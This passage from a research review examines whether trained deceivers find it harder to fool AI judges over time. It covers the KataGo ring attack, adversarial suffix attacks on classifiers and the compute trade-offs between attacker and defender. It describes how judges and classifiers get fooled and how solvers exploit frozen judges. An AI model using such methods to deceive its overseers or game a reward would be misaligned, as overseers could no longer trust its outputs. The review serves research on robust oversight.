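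### Stronger deceivers and questions without answers

The experiments with math solutions support a limited version of the claim that deception gets harder. If somebody supplies correct labels, and the judge is neither too weak nor too similar to the deceiver, a new deceiver of the same kind needs more training to fool later judges than earlier ones. How much more is often unknown, because the attacks stopped after 8,000 steps.

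A stronger deceiver could undo the gain. If a judge has a hundredth of the deceiver's computing power and the developer increases only the deceiver's power tenfold, the ratio falls to a thousandth. At that ratio, Kirchner and colleagues found that most attacks kept working for several rounds. Another tenfold increase brings the ratio to a ten-thousandth, at which training broke down. These results are only a rough guide, because the experiments changed the ratio by shrinking the judge. The worst results may be due to the smallest judge's limited ability, in which case a more capable judge might cope with the same ratio.

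One result from Juneja and colleagues is more encouraging. They used their 8-billion-parameter judge to reward a new 12-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy on a standard set of math problems rose from 76.8% to 86.8%. A model rewarded for correct final answers reached 80.0%. The new model could have learned to exploit the judge instead, as Wang's solvers did with frozen judges that had never practiced against a deceiver. But nothing rewarded the new model for being wrong, so the result is better evidence about accidental exploitation than about a determined attack.

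The need for known answers is a harder problem. Kirchner and colleagues could train the next judge on the sneaky player's best lies only because they had known answers to identify them as lies. They suggest that a judge trained on many subjects with known answers might also work on subjects without them, but they trained on only one set of problems and did not test this.

Juneja and colleagues provide a little evidence of such transfer. Their judge was trained only on mathematics, yet on college-level science questions it improved solvers' accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7 points over the best earlier judge of its type. With the weakest solver, however, a method without a trained judge was more accurate (47.6% versus 43.2%). The solvers' errors were also unintended, and a judge may learn to catch such errors more easily than lies designed to get past it.

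A more direct test would train a judge on easy problems with known answers, freeze it, and then train a deceiver against it on hard problems whose answers only the researchers know. If later judges still took longer to fool, the trend would hold even on questions where the judge had received no corrections. None of these five experiments included such a test.

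## Arms races in Go and text classification

Researchers have also run arms races in the board game Go and in text filtering, where correct answers are readily available. The rules of Go determine who won, so a program always gets feedback when it falls for a trick. Someone training a spam filter already knows which training messages are spam. The feedback premise therefore holds in full, and a defender that keeps losing must do so for another reason, such as an attacker that finds new tricks too quickly or corrections that cover too little. The defender corresponds to the judge and the attacker to the deceiver, but there is no honest advocate to point out the trick.

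### The ring attack on KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. In Go, a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) presented an attacker that lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, but it doesn't. The attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo, although even amateurs can beat the attacker.

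According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, KataGo's creator David Wu began training the program against this attack in December 2022. He started about one practice game in a thousand from a position where the attack was under way. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, report how later versions did against attackers trained to beat them:

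| KataGo version | Training against the ring attack | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% |

In all these games KataGo used 4,096 "visits", a measure of how much it looks ahead before each move. It needs only about 64 to play at a superhuman level. The rise from 47% to 75% doesn't show that KataGo became easier to fool, because the attackers' training also differed.

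Wu's corrections worked against the tricks they targeted. In February 2024 he added positions from two of the newest attackers, and by May one attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% and the other's from 91% to zero. But Tseng and colleagues then trained an older ring attacker for another 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), and it reached the 75% win rate in the last row.

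The attacker whose win rate fell to zero had steered KataGo into giving away two stones in a position where KataGo then needed to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbade the recapture. This attack didn't use a ring, and training against rings had done nothing to prevent it.

### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Tseng and colleagues also ran their own arms race, starting from the undefended KataGo and the original attacker. In each round they retrained the defender, which played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then froze the defender and retrained the attacker to beat it.

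The corrections lasted. With at least 16 visits, each defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. The players did not cycle back to old strategies, probably because the defender's training data still included games from every earlier round. This was unplanned, but it had the same effect as deliberately rehearsing against earlier attacks.

The defender still did not become sound. The ninth attacker won 59% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits and 42% when the defender used 65,536, the highest setting tested with this defender. The attacker had needed 26% as much computing power as the defender.

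That percentage depends on the accounting. Most of the defender's computing power went into learning Go in the first place, and the total also includes the attackers it practiced against. The table separates the cost of each correction from the cost of finding the next attack:

| Round | Correcting the defender (GPU-days) | Finding the next attack (GPU-days) | Most visits the attacker trained against |
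|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as correcting them. Fixing an attack that somebody has already used therefore takes relatively little computing power, but a developer who wants to fix attacks before an enemy uses them must also search for them.

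In the table, attacks also seem to become harder to find. The first attacker reached 1,024 visits in 238 GPU-days, while the fifth used 862 without getting past 32. But the researchers changed a setting in round 4 that probably made the defender play more strongly during the attacker's training, and they deliberately kept rounds 6 to 8 short. The ninth attacker also beat every earlier defender, including those that had held off the fifth, sixth and eighth attackers. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that those three attackers had got stuck with poor versions of the trick. If so, the weakness that the ninth attacker exploited had been there since the first round, and eight further corrections had not fixed it.

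The ninth attacker had an advantage because it had trained against the defender in every round. To test the final defender against an attacker without that history, the researchers took a copy of the original attacker from before it discovered the ring attack and trained it against that defender alone. The copy developed its own ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power, but won 4% at 4,096 visits. A second new attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

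The undefended KataGo had lost 72% of its games even with ten million visits, so the corrections made looking ahead more useful, at least against these two attackers. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute that ran the study, concludes that new attacks take more computing power to find than attacks on an undefended KataGo. That seems right when the defender looks far ahead. But at 256 visits, the first new attacker won over 60% of games after 500 GPU-days, fewer than the original attacker had needed to learn to beat the undefended program.

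The corrections also seem to have made the defender somewhat weaker at Go. When both sides used 4,096 visits, the original KataGo beat the final defender in 66% of games.

### One trick in many versions

All nine attackers and both newcomers used rings. The second attacker put a very large group inside the ring, and the ninth put a small diamond there. The attackers in rounds 4 to 6 first claimed territory of their own and then let the defender cut part of it off. People hardly notice these differences. Anyone who knows how to beat one of the nine attacks almost certainly knows how to beat them all, and amateurs can make the right defensive moves nearly every time.

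The defender apparently learned to handle rings with particular contents but did not learn the general rule that a ring can be captured. A reviewer would make a similar mistake if, after being fooled by a report on span 14 that used figures from span 12, they compared only those two spans from then on.

One possible cause of the weakness was the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small patches and might therefore misjudge a long ring. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. A retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The original attacker, which had never played it, won 2.5% at 512 visits. The researchers now suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never reach the positions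 that would expose its mistake. That could explain how the weakness arose, but not why so much training against ring attackers failed to remove it.

Some exploits are easier to fix than the ring. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes another attack, based on passing instead of placing a stone, that was simple to defend against.

### Ten tokens at the end of a message

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied defenders that classify text. They trained language models of many sizes, from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, to sort texts into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email, or positive and negative film reviews. The main attack adds ten tokens (words or parts of words) to the end of a text that the model had classified correctly. It uses the model's gradients to find promising replacements for individual added tokens, keeps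 the best one and repeats. The added tokens are usually gibberish, so the correct answer stays the same.

To defend a model, the researchers attacked 200 training texts in each round, added them to a pool with their correct labels, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Five rounds produce only 1,000 attacked texts, whereas a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 ten-token endings. So these corrections protected the model against far more attacks than it had seen in training, unlike the corrections in Go.

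Defensive training did not make the models immune, because an attacker could search for longer. Howe and colleagues measured how much computing power an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time against spam filters with different amounts of defensive training. At every model size, doubling the defender's computing power less than doubled what the attacker needed, so if both sides keep doubling, the attacker succeeds more and more often.

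Suppose, for example, that the compute needed for an attack grows with the square root of the compute spent on defensive training. A hundred times more defensive training then makes an attack take only ten times more compute. The attacker's compute still rises without limit, but it shrinks as a share of the defender's. This comparison describes growth rather than totals, because the defender trains once while this attacker has to search again for every text. A spammer with a million messages has to run a million searches.

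### Larger models

Size alone does not reliably protect a model. Without defensive training, larger film-review classifiers resisted the attack much better than small ones, but one spam filter was easier to fool than another with one-fiftieth the parameters. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures how much computation it takes to get language models to produce harmful answers, reports results consistent with this.

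With defensive training, however, larger models needed fewer rounds than smaller ones to become equally robust, though each round took more compute. Each increase in size also raised the compute needed to attack a model relative to the compute needed to defend it. Howe and colleagues conclude that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will take more compute than defending it.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used their public data to measure how the amount of defensive training a spam filter needs grows with its size. The paper is a single-author preprint, but Canale registered the method and the decision rule before looking at the results. Across eight filter sizes, up to 2.6 billion parameters, the defensive training needed to bring the success rate of a 128-step attack down to 10% grew in proportion to N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters. The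 95% confidence interval for the exponent was 0.42 to 0.78.

A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much computation to defend. The same 128-step attack took roughly ten times as much, because each step runs the model. The computation for initial training also grows in proportion to model size in this family of models. Defense took about 0.3% as much computation as initial training for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest.

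The exponent may be too low because the smallest models trained for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, and attacks grew stronger more slowly in the longer runs. Canale thinks this probably inflated the compute figures for small models. The four smallest sizes shared one procedure, but the interval for their exponent runs from −0.37 to 0.87, too wide to settle the question. On three other tasks the estimates were between 0.35 and 0.49, though one was too uncertain to classify. The analysis also holds the number of attack steps fixed, so it doesn't cover an attacker that searches longer as models grow.

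Both studies found that training against a weak opponent gives little protection against a strong one. When the models trained only against random endings, no model of any size met Canale's target, and the stronger attack still succeeded at least 15% of the time.

Howe and colleagues also tested whether the defense still worked when the attack changed. The models had trained on attack strings placed at the end of a text. When the attacker inserted the string nine tenths of the way through, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When the attacker put it at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. Size therefore helped only against the smaller change. The result for the beginning of the text comes from a single training run at each size, because that attack took so much compute.

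### A lasting advantage, or too little practice

These experiments may mean that attackers have a lasting advantage. The attack method beat every defense that Tseng and colleagues tried, even though the defender was already superhuman at Go and the attacker could make only legal moves. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) suggests why. In its model, attackers combine skills, and a defender's coverage of each combination falls in proportion to 1/S as the number of combinations S grows. For example, 20 simple tricks can form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. A defender prepared for 95 combinations would cover half of the pairs but only about 8% of the sets of three.

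This calculation assumes that preparing for one combination doesn't help against any other, but one rule protects an amateur Go player against every kind of ring. The number of combinations matters much less to a defender that learns such rules, so the dispute is mostly about whether training can teach them.

Alternatively, the defenders may have trained against too few attackers, or attackers that were too similar. There were only nine, and each was a modified version of the last. Tseng and colleagues think a Go program might become fully robust if it trained against a large enough collection of attacks, which would require more efficient ways to find them. They also suggest training methods that maintain a varied population of opponents or aim more directly at an equilibrium.

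Results from other games are mixed. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained a program called Solly to play Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, with a method designed to approach an equilibrium. It then froze copies of Solly from different stages of training and trained a new opponent to exploit each one. Against the more advanced copies, the opponent won only about 0.25 units per round, compared with 2 for a player who won every round with a successful bid, though a better exploiter might win more.

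*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports less success with the fighting game Street Fighter. The programs defended when people attacked, but people could beat them fairly consistently by playing defensively and timing low kicks well. The study concludes that existing methods for training competing players do not easily produce players that cannot be exploited.

The evidence that more practice and larger models help the defender is strongest for variations on a known trick. Large classifiers handled a string that had moved slightly, and the final KataGo defender beat two new ring attackers once it looked far enough ahead. For tricks of a different kind, the evidence favors the attacker. KataGo was still vulnerable to the attack that made it give away stones after it had practiced against rings. Even the largest classifiers, trained on strings at the end of the text, could be fooled by strings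 at the beginning. A defender might still win by practicing against enough different kinds of trick, but none of these studies shows how many kinds there are.

### How far the comparison with judging holds

The Go defender had to work out from lost games what had gone wrong. A novice improves as soon as somebody explains that the ring is in danger, and an honest advocate in a debate could give a judge that kind of explanation. In this respect, the Go results may understate how well judges can do.

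But the critic has to notice the danger first. Debate training often uses one model for both sides. If self-play caused KataGo's weakness, a second copy of KataGo would be a poor critic because it would overlook the same ring. An amateur would be a better critic despite being a much weaker player. A developer may therefore gain more from a critic with different weaknesses than from a stronger one.

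The attackers also had advantages that a deceiver might not have. The Go attackers could query the defender's network for its response to any position, and the main attack on the classifiers used their internal gradients. A deceiver facing a human judge has neither kind of access and gets far fewer tries. Each attacker also trained against a defender that stayed fixed. Tseng and colleagues suggest defenses that update while an attacker is still learning.

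In other ways, judging arguments is harder than these tasks. A Go player can choose only among legal moves, while a deceiver can write anything. A spam message altered to fool a classifier is still spam, and the gibberish added at the end gives no reason to accept it. A false argument about a bridge can consist entirely of relevant and plausible statements, so the judge can't protect itself by ignoring text that looks odd. If the judge accepts such an argument, there is also no final score, as there is in Go, to reveal the mistake.
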